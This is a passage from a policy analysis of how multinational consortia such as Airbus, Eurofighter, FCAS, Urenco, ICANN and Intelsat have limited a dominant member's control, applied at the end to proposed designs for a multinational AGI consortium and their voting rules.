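The Dubna institute, which Russia dominates, thus kept a relationship with CERN that Russia itself had lost. Before CERN's decision, the physicist Andrei Rostovtsev told the news site T-invariant that Dubna might remain a "window to the West" for Russian scientists. Hryn'ova thinks this is dangerous. She documents the institute's ties to weapons makers in the town, including a cruise missile producer that its research plans have named as a participant in a computing project. She also argues that foreign scientists on its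 advisory bodies give it an international reputation that its real management does not deserve. Ukraine imposed sanctions on the institute in August 2025.

Her evidence of links between the institute and the arms industry is stronger than her evidence that work at CERN has improved particular weapons. CERN's decision is also defensible, because the institute is legally separate from Russia and ending the agreement would have affected physicists from the institute's other member states. But that defence depends on the institute's formal independence, which gives those states little control over it.

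## Airbus and European defence programmes: consortia without a single dominant member

Airbus, the European aircraft maker, began with two equal owners, one French and one German, and neither country has ever been able to run it alone, whereas Russia pays most of the Dubna institute's bills and holds most of its jobs. If two owners have half the votes each and a decision needs more than half, each has complete power to prevent a decision on Coleman's measures, but a power of only 1/3 to initiate one. Near equals therefore tend to fight over things they can divide, such as work, factories and top jobs. The main danger for such a consortium is deadlock, or a compromise that costs too much because every member had to get a share.

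### Airbus before the merger

Airbus Industrie was founded in 1970 as a partnership under a French legal form that let firms run a joint business while remaining separate companies. Spain's CASA joined in 1971 and British Aerospace in 1979.

| Date | French side | German side | Spain | Britain | How the owners decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 50% | 50% | None | None | Both had to agree |
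| 1971 | 47.9% | 47.9% | 4.2% | None | Consensus on major questions |
| 1979 | 37.9% | 37.9% | 4.2% | 20% | Consensus on major questions |
| 2000 (EADS) | About 30% | About 30% | 5.5% | 20% of Airbus itself, until 2006 | Seven of eleven directors |
| 2013 (EADS) | Up to 12% | Up to 12% | About 4% | None | Simple majority of the board on most matters |

The owners had good reason to prefer consensus, because voting by share would have given them influence out of proportion to their stakes. From 1971 to 1978, a simple majority rule would have let Spain, with 4.2 percent, decide every disagreement between the French and German partners, since neither held a majority alone. After 1979 any two of the three large partners had a majority, so Spain's votes could never have changed a result, and Britain's 20 percent would have carried as much weight as France's 37.9 percent.

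Airbus Industrie's owners were also its suppliers. Britain built the wings, Germany much of the fuselage, France the cockpit and Spain the tailplane. Each sold its parts to the consortium at a negotiated price, without having to show the others what they had cost to make. A partner that overcharged kept the whole gain and bore only part of the consortium's loss. When the owners turned Airbus into an ordinary company in 2001, they expected to save about €350 million a year, less than 2 percent of its sales, so by their own estimate the old structure wasted money but not enough to ruin the business.

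### Paired leaders and the A380

In July 2000 Airbus's French, German and Spanish owners merged into EADS, a Dutch-registered company that also made helicopters, missiles and military aircraft. The French state and the Lagardère group held about 30 percent through a joint holding company, the German carmaker DaimlerChrysler held about 30 percent, and Spain's state holding company held 5.5 percent. EADS had two chairmen, two chief executives and two head offices, in Paris and near Munich.

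The French and German sides each nominated five of the eleven directors, including one independent, and Spain nominated one. Decisions needed seven votes. If each side's nominees voted together, nothing could pass unless both sides agreed, because five votes plus Spain's made only six. When they agreed, they had ten votes and did not need Spain.

The A380, the largest airliner ever built, exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Airbus assembled the aircraft in Toulouse, but made parts of the fuselage and fitted the cabins in Hamburg. Engineers in Hamburg used an older version of the design software than those in Toulouse, and the two versions did not exchange data reliably. Many of the wiring bundles that arrived in Toulouse from Hamburg were too short. Each aircraft needed about 530 kilometres of wire, and EADS had to send hundreds of German workers to France to refit the wiring by hand.

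On 14 June 2006, the day after EADS announced a second delay to the A380, its shares fell by 26 percent. One of its chief executives, Noël Forgeard, and the head of Airbus, Gustav Humbert, resigned in July. By October the aircraft was about two years late, and EADS expected to lose €4.8 billion in profits by 2010.

National balance was only part of the cause. Boeing, which had no rival governments among its owners, delivered its 787 more than three years late after spreading the work among suppliers around the world. But the balance at EADS probably made the problem harder to find and fix, because neither national organisation had authority over the other's tools, and managers could appeal to their own side's shareholders.

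In July 2007 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, agreed to end the paired leadership posts at EADS. The company got one chairman, a German, and one chief executive, a Frenchman, while a German became head of Airbus. Most board decisions now needed only a simple majority, but the core shareholders kept a veto over some. Governments also watched how EADS divided job cuts among countries. Its recovery plan cut 4,300 jobs in France, 3,700 in Germany, 1,600 in Britain and 400 in Spain.

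### The reform of 2012 and 2013

The next change came after EADS tried to merge with the British arms company BAE Systems in 2012 and the governments could not agree on terms. Britain worried about state influence over the merged company, according to The Local's *Berlin and Paris revamp strategic EADS holdings* (2012), and Germany opposed the deal. FlightGlobal reported that the private shareholders Daimler and Lagardère, which each held more than 7 percent of EADS, wanted to sell, as did the German state bank KfW, which held a similar stake.

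The old pact had tied all these owners together. The Dutch regulator's register (AFM, *Société de Gestion, de l'Aéronautique, de la Défence et de l'Espace*, 2012) lists 372,978,893 votes for the French holding company through a voting agreement, about 45 percent of the total. It lists the same number for Spain's state holding company, the smallest member, because every member of the pact counted as controlling the whole bloc.

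In December 2012 the owners agreed to replace the pact. France and Germany would hold up to 12 percent each and Spain about 4 percent, and the portion open to other investors would rise from 49 to over 70 percent, according to EADS (2012). France and Germany also gave up their vetoes over key decisions, according to AIN's *EADS Cleans Up Its State Shareholder Act* (2012). France had 15 percent, so to keep the two states equal it agreed to place the extra 3 percent in a Dutch foundation that would not vote, according to DW's *New EADS shareholdings* (2012). Germany, which had left Daimler and the banks to hold the German stake, became a direct shareholder for the first time.

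Shareholders approved the change in March 2013. The three states kept some protections, including rights over sensitive military work and a 15 percent limit on any other owner's stake. Changing the company's articles takes at least two thirds of the votes cast, so the states, with 28 percent of the shares between them, could still block a change if fewer than 84 percent of the shares voted.

Managers gained a good deal of freedom. EADS, later renamed Airbus, moved its head office to Toulouse, and in 2019 it decided to end A380 production because too few airlines wanted the aircraft. Governments could still use funding to influence decisions on which they had lost their votes. Germany held back about €600 million of a promised loan for the A350 airliner because it wanted more of the work, and Airbus eventually did without the money. When the pandemic forced Airbus to plan 15,000 job cuts in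 2020, it proposed 5,000 in France and 5,100 in Germany. The numbers were close partly because the two countries had similar workforces, a result of decades of bargaining.

### Eurofighter and A400M

Airlines could refuse to buy an Airbus that was late or expensive. The main customers for a fighter are the governments of the countries that build it, so these governments have less reason than airlines to put price before jobs.

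Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain launched the Eurofighter in the 1980s and divided the work according to how many aircraft each planned to buy. France had left the talks in 1985 because it wanted to lead the design and needed a lighter aircraft that could fly from a carrier, and it built the Rafale alone.

| Member | Planned orders, 1980s | Share of the work | Planned orders, 1998 | Share of production |
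|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 250 | 33% | 232 | 37.4% |
| Germany | 250 | 33% | 180 | 29.0% |
| Italy | 165 | 21% | 121 | 19.5% |
| Spain | 100 | 13% | 87 | 14.0% |

After the Cold War, Germany wanted to reduce its order to 140 aircraft, which would have cut its share of production to about 24 percent. It refused to lose that much work, and in 1996 it settled the argument by agreeing to buy 40 more. Tying production shares to orders had given members a reason to promise large orders at the start, and it then led Germany to buy fighters partly to protect its factories. By 2009 the four members had still placed firm orders for only 472 of the 620 aircraft they had promised to buy.

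The A400M, a military transport aircraft, was meant to avoid this. In 2003 seven countries ordered 180 for about €20 billion through OCCAR, an agency that manages joint European arms programmes. OCCAR's members are supposed to balance work over many programmes and years rather than within each programme. Airbus accepted a fixed price and assembled every aircraft in Seville, whereas the Eurofighter has an assembly line in each of its four partner countries.

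Governments still insisted on a European engine for political reasons, so a new consortium of four firms won the contract over a Canadian offer that was reportedly about a fifth cheaper. The engine's control software was one of the main causes of delay, and the first aircraft arrived in 2013, about four years late. In 2010 the governments agreed to pay another €2 billion, advance €1.5 billion against future exports, and accept ten fewer aircraft. EADS absorbed most of the remaining overrun. The fixed price shifted part of the cost of bad compromises from taxpayers to the company, but it did not stop governments from insisting on them.

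Small orders are still a problem. In June 2025 OCCAR agreed to bring forward seven deliveries to France and Spain, and Airbus (2025) said this would make future production more predictable.

### How much work sharing costs

Nobody builds the same aircraft twice, once alone and once with partners, so every estimate compares a real programme with an imagined one. Defence economists often use a rule of thumb drawn from past projects. If one country could develop an aircraft for a cost C in a time T, then n countries together will need about

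- C × √n in total, or C / √n each
- T × ∛n in time

For the Eurofighter's four members, this rule implies twice the total development cost and nearly 60 percent more time, though each country pays only half what it would have paid alone. This explains why governments keep cooperating even though cooperation is inefficient. But the rule is based on few programmes, and it doesn't account for differences in how much the members of a consortium disagree.

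Collaboration should, however, lower production costs, because larger orders give workers more practice and they get faster. If each doubling of output cuts the unit cost by 10 percent, a typical assumption for aircraft, building 620 instead of Britain's 232 saves about 14 percent per aircraft. Members lose some of this saving when they insist on their own assembly lines.

Comparing real programmes gives a less clear answer, because the Rafale had a single leader and was neither cheap nor quick. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2011 that each British Eurofighter would cost 75 percent more than planned, and the aircraft was four and a half years late. But Britain expected to spend £20.2 billion on 160 aircraft, including development, or about €145 million each at the exchange rate of the time. By France's own figures, each Rafale cost roughly €160 million. The Rafale entered service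 in 2001, only two years before the Eurofighter. The comparison is rough because the aircraft and the accounting methods differ.

### The fight over FCAS

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. The programme centred on a new fighter that would fly with drones and share data over a "combat cloud". The French firm Dassault, maker of the Rafale, was to lead work on the fighter. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain.

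The three countries were to share the cost and the work equally, which gave Airbus's German and Spanish units two thirds of the fighter, according to SLDinfo's *The Paris Air Show 2025 and Tales of FCAS* (2025). Under simple majority voting, three independent members have equal power, but a company that casts two of the three votes always wins. Dassault therefore saw a majority against it, although the governments saw the three partners as equals. Its chief executive, Éric Trappier, told French deputies that the company was "one against two" and had to negotiate constantly, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2025).

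Trappier preferred the example of nEUROn, an experimental combat drone that six countries had built under Dassault's leadership. France openly paid 51 percent of the cost in return for control, and Dassault divided the work by skill while giving each country a share. But nEUROn was a cheap demonstrator that no air force depended on, so its partners had much less to lose by accepting a leader.

The dispute became most serious over the choice of subcontractors. Airbus was the contract's lead subcontractor for Germany and Spain, so Dassault had to negotiate with it over which firms would do those countries' share of the work (SLDinfo, *How to Manage the New Fighter Project*). In July 2025 Trappier denied that Dassault wanted 80 percent of the work. He wanted to choose suppliers and replace those that performed badly, and he objected to holding a vote before every decision (FlightGlobal, 2025).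 Tran's *Coalition of the Unwilling* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Dassault still accepted one third of the work but insisted on choosing the subcontractors. This would have let Dassault decide which German and Spanish firms learned to build what. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, blamed the deadlock on different ideas of "what leadership means, what co-operation means" (FlightGlobal).

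The governments had tried to keep the balance across several projects. According to *SCAF's question mark* (Barone, 2026), Airbus led the combat cloud, and its leadership of Eurodrone, a separate surveillance drone, helped to offset Dassault's role on the fighter. The French Senate's *Committee Examination* reports that Germany had also asked for parallels with a joint tank project. Linking projects in this way makes it easier to strike a bargain, but it also lets a dispute spread from one project to another. In July 2026 Trappier told the French Senate that Airbus had tried to push Dassault out of Eurodrone, according to Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture* (2026).

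By then Germany and France had abandoned the joint fighter. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron met in Montenegro in early June and concluded that they could not break the deadlock, according to *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026). The remaining systems were to keep the FCAS name, which helped Macron avoid declaring the whole €100 billion project over.

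Better rules might not have saved the joint fighter, because France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, and Merz said Germany needed neither capability. In May, Faury had suggested that the partners build more than one aircraft (Jennings, 2026, *Airbus CEO touts multiple aircraft solution to NGF impasse*). That would have ended the fight over leadership but lost most of the savings from cooperating.

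Equal shares do not always produce deadlock. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a rival fighter, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), through a company in which each country's industry holds a third. The company won a £4.6 billion development contract in July 2026. The three countries want the aircraft by 2035, Japan especially, and no firm represents two of them. But the aircraft has not yet flown, and the Eurofighter's members had their worst arguments after they had begun to cut orders.

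At the end of 2026 neither France nor Germany had a replacement. Trappier says that Dassault can design a fighter alone but cannot pay for it, and proposes an improved Rafale as the fallback. Germany expects to choose by the end of March 2027 between joining GCAP and building a new aircraft with Airbus and other European partners for the early 2040s, according to dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026). Prior's *$87 Billion Defense Prize Hangs Over Germany's Next-Generation Fighter Jet Decision* (2026) reports that Germany has also considered buying more American F-35s in the meantime. The failure to share control in Europe may therefore leave Germany more dependent on an American supplier that it cannot outvote.

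### What the smaller members got

The balance at EADS mainly protected France and Germany from each other. No Spaniard has been chief executive of EADS or Airbus, and Spain's director could not break a tie. Merz and Macron decided between themselves to give up on the fighter, although Spain had an equal third of the project.

Spain gained more industrial work than voting power. It has the A400M assembly line and its own Eurofighter assembly line, and it builds the Eurofighter's right wing. It also has a veto in the Eurofighter programme, where the member countries must decide unanimously. These gains came from Spain's orders and from skills that CASA already had, so they depended less on relations between the two largest members.

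Britain's BAE Systems had a right to sell its 20 percent stake in Airbus and used it in 2006, as the A380 crisis broke. The independent valuation came to €2.75 billion, well below what BAE had hoped for, so BAE bore the cost of a failure that had begun between Airbus's Hamburg and Toulouse sites. Airbus no longer has a British owner or a British vote, but British factories still make the wings of its airliners because moving that work would be slow and expensive.

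Latecomers are in the weakest position, even when they are large countries. *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026) cites a November 2026 *Financial Times* report that Italy's defence minister opposed an equal role for Germany in GCAP and proposed observer status, which would give Germany no part in designing the aircraft. Italy denied this and said that observer status would be a step toward full membership. Germany has a far larger economy than Italy, but Italy and its partners have already divided the work. Spain's position depends on what Germany decides. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) describes a German defence ministry paper that reportedly favours building with Sweden and Spain. A German move to GCAP could leave Spain looking for a new partner.

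## Which rules and conditions have reduced one member's control

At Airbus, France and Germany could restrain each other because neither was much stronger. When one member is dominant, its partners have to rely on rules, or on conditions such as a rival supplier they can turn to. Urenco and the internet's naming system help show what rules can do. Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, has kept its ownership in equal thirds for 55 years. In 2016 the United States gave up a legal power over the naming system that no other country could have taken from it.

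### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Most nuclear reactors and some nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which contains more of the isotope that splits easily. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been working on centrifuges when they signed a treaty to develop them together, in the Dutch town of Almelo in March 1970. The treaty's text is in the UK Government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971).

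Each country in Urenco, or a company it named, had a right to an equal stake. The British and Dutch states still own a third each, and two German energy companies, E.ON and RWE, own a sixth each.

A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises Urenco and must decide everything unanimously. Urenco needs the committee's approval to export equipment, license the technology abroad, change its ownership or choose the site of a major plant. The committee can also issue binding directives to the company on these subjects. On Coleman's measures, each government's power to prevent a decision is 1, the maximum, and its power to initiate one is 1/7.

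A government with such a veto might try to deny a partner fuel by blocking new capacity. Article III makes this harder by requiring Urenco to meet orders from customers in any of the three countries if that country covers whatever extra cost the company and the other governments will not. The guarantee is incomplete because the committee must still agree on where to build.

The treaty also prevents any partner from building up a private lead in the technology:

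- Each government had to license its existing centrifuge rights to the joint enterprises. It received royalties according to how much those rights contributed to the first joint plant design.
- Inventions from the joint research belong to the joint enterprises.
- A government that wants to run its own commercial research programme must first offer the programme to the joint enterprises, which have four months to accept. It must later offer them the results as well.
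- No government may enrich uranium commercially with centrifuges outside the partnership.

A member could give a year's notice to leave once the treaty had been in force for ten years, so none could leave before July 1982. After a member left, the promises on secrecy and nuclear weapons would continue until the members agreed on replacements.

Urenco has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. A fourth, at Eunice in New Mexico, has about a quarter of Urenco's capacity. The three governments and the United States had to sign a separate agreement before European centrifuges could operate there (reproduced in umweltFAIRaendern's *URENCO Vertrag von Washington*, 2012). A later treaty, available on the Laka Foundation's website, confirms that this agreement still applies to Eunice. When the French company Areva wanted to replace its older plant with Urenco's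 centrifuges, France also needed a treaty with all three governments, which the UK Government published.

Secrets were harder to control than exports. A country that receives classified material may not lower the material's classification without the consent of the country it came from, and visitors to restricted areas need clearance from their own government. But only the country where a leak happens can investigate and prosecute it. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor, where he had access to centrifuge designs. He took what he had learned to Pakistan, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya. Britain and West Germany had shared their secrets with the Netherlands and had to rely on Dutch security.

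The best-known dispute between the governments was over a contract to supply Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Dutch parliament delayed the contract in the late 1970s because it wanted stricter safeguards than Britain and West Germany did, but the Netherlands eventually consented. The smallest partner could delay the two larger ones, but Urenco has never had a dominant member, so its history is not evidence that these rules would restrain one.

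Eurodif, a rival consortium, shows that shares can be of little use to a partner that has neither a plant nor the knowledge to build one. France founded it in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden, but the plant was in France and used French technology. In 1975 Iran bought an indirect stake of 10 percent, which was supposed to entitle it to a tenth of the uranium. Relations with France broke down after Iran's revolution in 1979, and Iran never received any uranium.

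### The American contract with ICANN

Computers find internet addresses using the root zone, a master list of address endings, such as .com and .uk, and the servers responsible for each. Since 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit company in California, has coordinated this list. No state owns ICANN, so it is not a consortium. Its board makes the decisions, and governments advise it through a committee.

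The US government could do more than advise ICANN. ICANN managed the root zone, the list of top-level domains, under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. ICANN proposed each change, NTIA authorised it, and Verisign, an American company, entered it. The United States could therefore have blocked any new top-level domain by withholding authorisation.

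It had a reason to do so in 2011. A company had applied to run .xxx, an ending for pornography, and the Bush administration had told ICANN in 2005 of nearly 6,000 letters and emails expressing concern. ICANN rejected the application in 2007, but in 2010 an independent review panel found that it had not treated the applicant fairly. In March 2011 the board approved .xxx by 9 votes to 3, with four abstentions, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Media Comments on ICANN's Approval of .XXX* (2011). (The coalition represents the adult industry and opposed .xxx too.)

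Lawrence Strickling, who ran NTIA, said that ICANN had ignored the clear advice of governments (Murphy, 2011, *US upset with ICANN over .xxx*). On 6 April Neelie Kroes, a vice-president of the European Commission, asked the United States to delay the new .xxx domain. About ten days later NTIA told Verisign to add it. Strickling told Kroes that it would not serve American interests "unilaterally to reverse the decision" (Murphy, 2011, *Did Europe ask America to block .xxx?*).

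The United States thus accepted a result it disliked and could still have prevented. But this was not a full conflict case, because the United States lost to ICANN's board and not to most other governments, several of which also opposed .xxx. The stakes were also low. In 2012 Strickling described similar requests to overturn or delay ICANN's plan for many more domain endings, which NTIA had also declined (Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *No ‘supranational regulatory body’ should govern the Internet, say U.S. officials*).

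### How the contract ended

The United States refrained from using the power before it gave it up. In 1998 it promised to give up the power by the autumn of 2006, but it changed its mind in June 2005, as *Jurisdiction the Taboo Topic at ICANN* recounts. *IANA contract only for US companies* (Murphy, 2011) reports that in 2011 the United States restricted bids for the next IANA contract to wholly American organisations.

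The Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025) says American control persisted partly because of ICANN's early instability and lack of accountability. It adds that the American refusal to give up control set off international conflicts over who should govern the internet. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 made that refusal harder to defend. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its role, but it ruled out any replacement led by governments.

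NTIA extended the contract by a year to September 2016 and had options to extend it for up to three more years, according to its *An Update on the IANA Transition*. It let the contract expire on 1 October 2016. On 20 October, it stopped requiring Verisign to get its approval for changes, according to NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship of the IANA Functions* (2016). By then, ICANN and Verisign had run the new procedure alongside the old one for 90 days to check that it worked without NTIA.

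The United States still has legal influence over ICANN, which is a California company subject to American courts and sanctions. ICANN needs a licence from the US Treasury to accredit a registrar (a firm that sells internet names) from a country under sanctions. According to ICANN's *Jurisdiction Sub-Group Final Report and Recommendations* (2018), ICANN was not obliged to apply for such licences. The group recommended requiring ICANN to make its best efforts to get them. It also found that some foreign registrars seemed to be applying American sanctions to their own customers because they wrongly believed their contracts with ICANN required it.

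Reformers did not try to move ICANN abroad as part of the handover. Their new powers over its board depended on California non-profit law, and American conservatives were already calling the handover a gift to Russia and China, according to the Internet Governance Project. American courts can still hear cases about the naming system. Law360's *Verisign, ICANN Accused Of Locking In .Com Monopoly* reports on a consumer lawsuit in a California federal court over the sale of .com names.

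The handover reduced American control, because an official can no longer block a change by withholding a signature. In a crisis, though, Congress or a court could still give orders to ICANN and Verisign. The best protection against such orders is technical, because twelve organisations run the servers that publish the root zone, and three of them are based in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Network operators abroad could also ignore an American change.

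### The features compared

Seven features recur in the cases as ways to limit one member's control.

| Feature | Where it was tried | Did the dominant member then lose a conflict? | What else had changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote cap | Intelsat, from 1973 | None that depended on the cap | The American share of use fell far below the cap |
| Double majority | Intelsat's board, changes to the IMF's charter | No clear case | At the IMF, the United States kept its veto |
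| Manager independent of any member | Intelsat from 1979, ITER | Intelsat's head opposed the United States over rival satellites, but it allowed them anyway | The American share of votes had dropped to 22 percent by 1985 |
| Expiry date | Intelsat's interim rules, ICANN's contract | Yes, at Intelsat in 1971; the United States ended its role at ICANN by choice | Europe was developing satellites; Snowden had embarrassed the United States |
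| Rights to the technology | Urenco | No dominant member to test it | All three partners already had centrifuge programmes |
| Several sites | Urenco, Eurofighter | No dominant member to test it | The partners already had their own industries |
| Independent staff | IAEA | Yes, over its director general in 2005 | Little; the United States was still by far the strongest member |

Equal votes protect against one member's control less than they appear to. Members of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna had equal votes, but the Soviet Union still held the director's post for over 30 years. CERN also gives its members equal votes, but it has no dominant member, so its experience is not good evidence that equal votes would restrain one.

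A double majority requires both enough votes and enough members. Suppose one member has 60 of 100 votes and eight partners have 5 each. Under a simple majority of votes, the large member decides everything. If a proposal also needs the support of five of the nine members, the large member must persuade four partners. On Coleman's measures, its power to initiate action drops from 1 to about 0.47, while each partner's power to prevent action rises from zero to about 0.21. The large member can still block anything, because the partners have only 40 votes between them.

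The same device can strengthen a dominant member where members have equal votes. In the 1980s the United States paid the largest share of UNESCO's budget, but other members often outvoted it. According to Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order*, the United States proposed that decisions should also need the support of the main contributors. The other members refused, and the United States left.

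### Did the rules cause the losses?

Dominant members usually gave up some control after their lead had shrunk or a rival supplier had appeared. Europe escaped American conditions on launches by building its own rocket, Ariane, without changing any rule. When a new rule does follow a shift in power, it may only formalize what the partners could have obtained without it. A shrinking lead also does not always reduce control. As the American share of IMF votes fell, the members raised the threshold for major decisions to 85 percent, which preserved the American veto.

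Lipscy argues that outside options largely determine how fast institutions change. In the early 1980s Japan demanded more votes at both the IMF and the World Bank and threatened to withhold money. It got what it wanted much faster at the Bank. Japan's economy was the same size in both negotiations and both bodies weighted votes, so neither Japan's growth nor the voting system explains the difference. Lipscy's explanation is that many donors can provide development aid, whereas there are good reasons to have a single worldwide lender for financial crises. Japan's threat to take its money elsewhere was therefore more credible at the Bank.

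To show that a rule mattered by itself, a case would need to meet four conditions:

1. Documents from before the decision show that the dominant member opposed the result.
2. Its lead was still large, and its partners had no good substitute for what it supplied.
3. It accepted the result, although it could have overridden the decision or left.
4. It would probably have won under a rule that favoured it more.

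The reappointment of Mohamed ElBaradei as head of the IAEA in 2005 comes closest to showing that equal votes can reduce one member's control. The United States had openly opposed him but gave way, although it was at the height of its military power. With 61 percent of the votes, the share Comsat held in Intelsat, it could have blocked him alone. But each of the 35 members of the IAEA's board had one vote, so the United States could not block him without allies, and even close ones refused to help.

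The Intelsat renegotiation meets most of the conditions. In 1971 the United States agreed to give up its veto and Comsat's role as manager, although its own papers show it had wanted to keep both. It still had the West's only rockets able to launch such satellites, and Comsat still had a majority on the Committee. The obligation to renegotiate gave the partners an opportunity to seek these changes, but the United States also had less reason to resist by then, because it wanted European help in space and the global system was already working.

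In 1989, Britain and Germany got a larger IMF loan to Mexico postponed despite strong American support for it. The voting rule mattered because the United States did not have enough votes to pass the increase alone, but the delay was a small loss. The .xxx decision was also minor, and no rule required NTIA to approve it.

In Korea in 1950, the United States dropped its plan to let pilots pursue enemy aircraft into China after six allies objected, although no rule gave them a say. A leading state that needs its partners may therefore restrain itself without any rule, which makes it harder to attribute restraint to the rules in the other cases.

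When the stakes were higher, the United States often ignored the result or acted outside the body. It invaded Iraq in 2003 despite the IAEA inspectors' findings, and it left UNESCO in 1984 after being outvoted. Also in 1984, President Reagan cleared the way for satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat, whose management opposed them. The rules did not stop the United States, but they denied it an international endorsement or made acting alone politically damaging.

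### How well each feature is supported

The evidence supports the seven features to very different degrees. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. **Independent staff.** The IAEA's staff contradicted the United States over Iraq, and their head survived its opposition. Dubna's Soviet managers, by contrast, took instructions from Moscow.
2. **Expiry dates.** The renegotiation at Intelsat ended an American majority while the American lead in rockets was intact. A date works best if the leader loses something when it passes. The American promise to leave ICANN's affairs by 2006 had no such penalty, and the United States simply withdrew it.
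3. **A manager independent of any member.** Comsat's record shows how much a member can gain from managing the system. It is less clear how much its replacement achieved, because partners had already won a larger share of research contracts while Comsat was still in charge. ITER's central team is independent but weak, since the members control most of the money.
4. **Rights to the technology.** Urenco's rules have lasted, but no dominant member has tested them. The evidence that they matter comes mostly from partners that lacked such rights, as in Symphonie and Eurodif.
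5. **Several sites.** These have the same weakness as evidence, and the effect of a site is hard to separate from that of the skills and factories around it.
6. **Double majorities.** The arithmetic is clear, but no documented conflict turned on one.
7. **Vote caps.** Intelsat's cap did not end the American veto by itself, and the fall in American use later made it irrelevant.

This order would change if the danger were a sudden seizure, in which a state takes over a plant, cuts off a supply or forbids its companies to serve the partners. Votes, expiry dates and independent managers protect only against a gradual shift in control, because they work through meetings and contracts that the state can ignore. Independent staff can report a seizure, as inspectors can when they lose access to a site, but they cannot take the plant back.

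Holding rights to the technology and having several sites are the only conditions that offer much protection against seizure, and they work best together. If one of Urenco's host governments seized the plant on its territory, the others would still have their own plants, trained staff and a legal claim to the designs. Copies of the root zone on foreign servers offer similar protection. But if every site depends on one member for an essential part, that member can stop them all without seizing any. F-35 fleets have a similar weakness.

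No partner in these cases used a second site to survive a seizure, so the case for this protection rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Each extra site also costs money and gives more people access to secrets. A partner that can carry on alone can leave, or lose the technology to someone like Khan.

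## What the cases predict for a multinational AGI consortium

No consortium has tried to build AGI, so we can only compare past cases with proposed designs. These designs differ most in who would make the decisions.

### Five designs

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). To end the race between developers, its members would ban advanced AI development everywhere else. But this monopoly would also make control of MAGIC more valuable, because a member that lost influence over it could not develop advanced AI elsewhere.

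MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026, proposes a consortium founded by the United States and eight other countries. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would stop training frontier models (the most capable ones) on their own and would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. Votes would be allocated according to equity. MacAskill calls this a best guess and expects many of the details to be wrong.

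Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an American-led partnership in which allied governments would have less say than the United States. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and weighted votes like the IMF's. Any of these could cause gridlock or let the partners outvote the United States, so Belfield expects Washington to decide after notifying or consulting its allies, who could object or withdraw. One of Belfield's models is the F-35 programme, in which partners got access according to what they contributed.

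*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, proposes that "bridge powers" build models together without either superpower. Bridge powers are countries that have researchers, data and computers but not enough to reach the frontier alone. The blueprint leaves the voting rules to the founders and mainly recommends that decisions be quick.

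*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies, rather than a body of states, would build AGI and sell shares around the world, including to foreign governments. The host government, probably the United States, could still block a product or stop development. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. With votes this unequal, wide ownership would not guarantee wide control, though Bostrom would prefer to distribute both widely.

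### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

Governments have mostly discussed how to inspect AI, not how to build it together. In July 2026, United Nations members held their first meeting devoted to governing AI, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

In September, 21 countries and the European Commission went further. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they asked companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI passes certain thresholds. Such an institution would resemble the IAEA more than Intelsat. Stanciuc noted that Britain, France, Japan and India were missing, as well as the United States and China, although the British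 prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

Britain, France and Japan signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They promised common methods for evaluating models and better reporting of serious incidents. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so American firms accepted commitments that their own government did not sign.

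Of the nine founding countries MacAskill proposes, Canada and the Netherlands signed both texts, and Australia, Germany, Britain and Japan signed one each. MacAskill recommends that democracies other than the United States form a coalition before they approach Washington, because together they would have more bargaining power. The overlapping signatures could be a start for this coalition, but only on oversight. The planned European laboratory, which would build AI jointly, resembles the Oxford blueprint but has only European members.

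### What 52 percent of the equity would buy

MacAskill divides the project's equity into 100 points. The United States gets 52 and the other eight founders get 15 between them. Another 10 go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models without the project's permission. Investors, including companies, can buy the remaining 23 in stages, but only states can vote.

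Most decisions need only a simple majority, so Washington could make them alone. The exceptions include which laboratory to hire, what rules the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough computers can use to run a copy). According to MacAskill's summary, these major decisions need both two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

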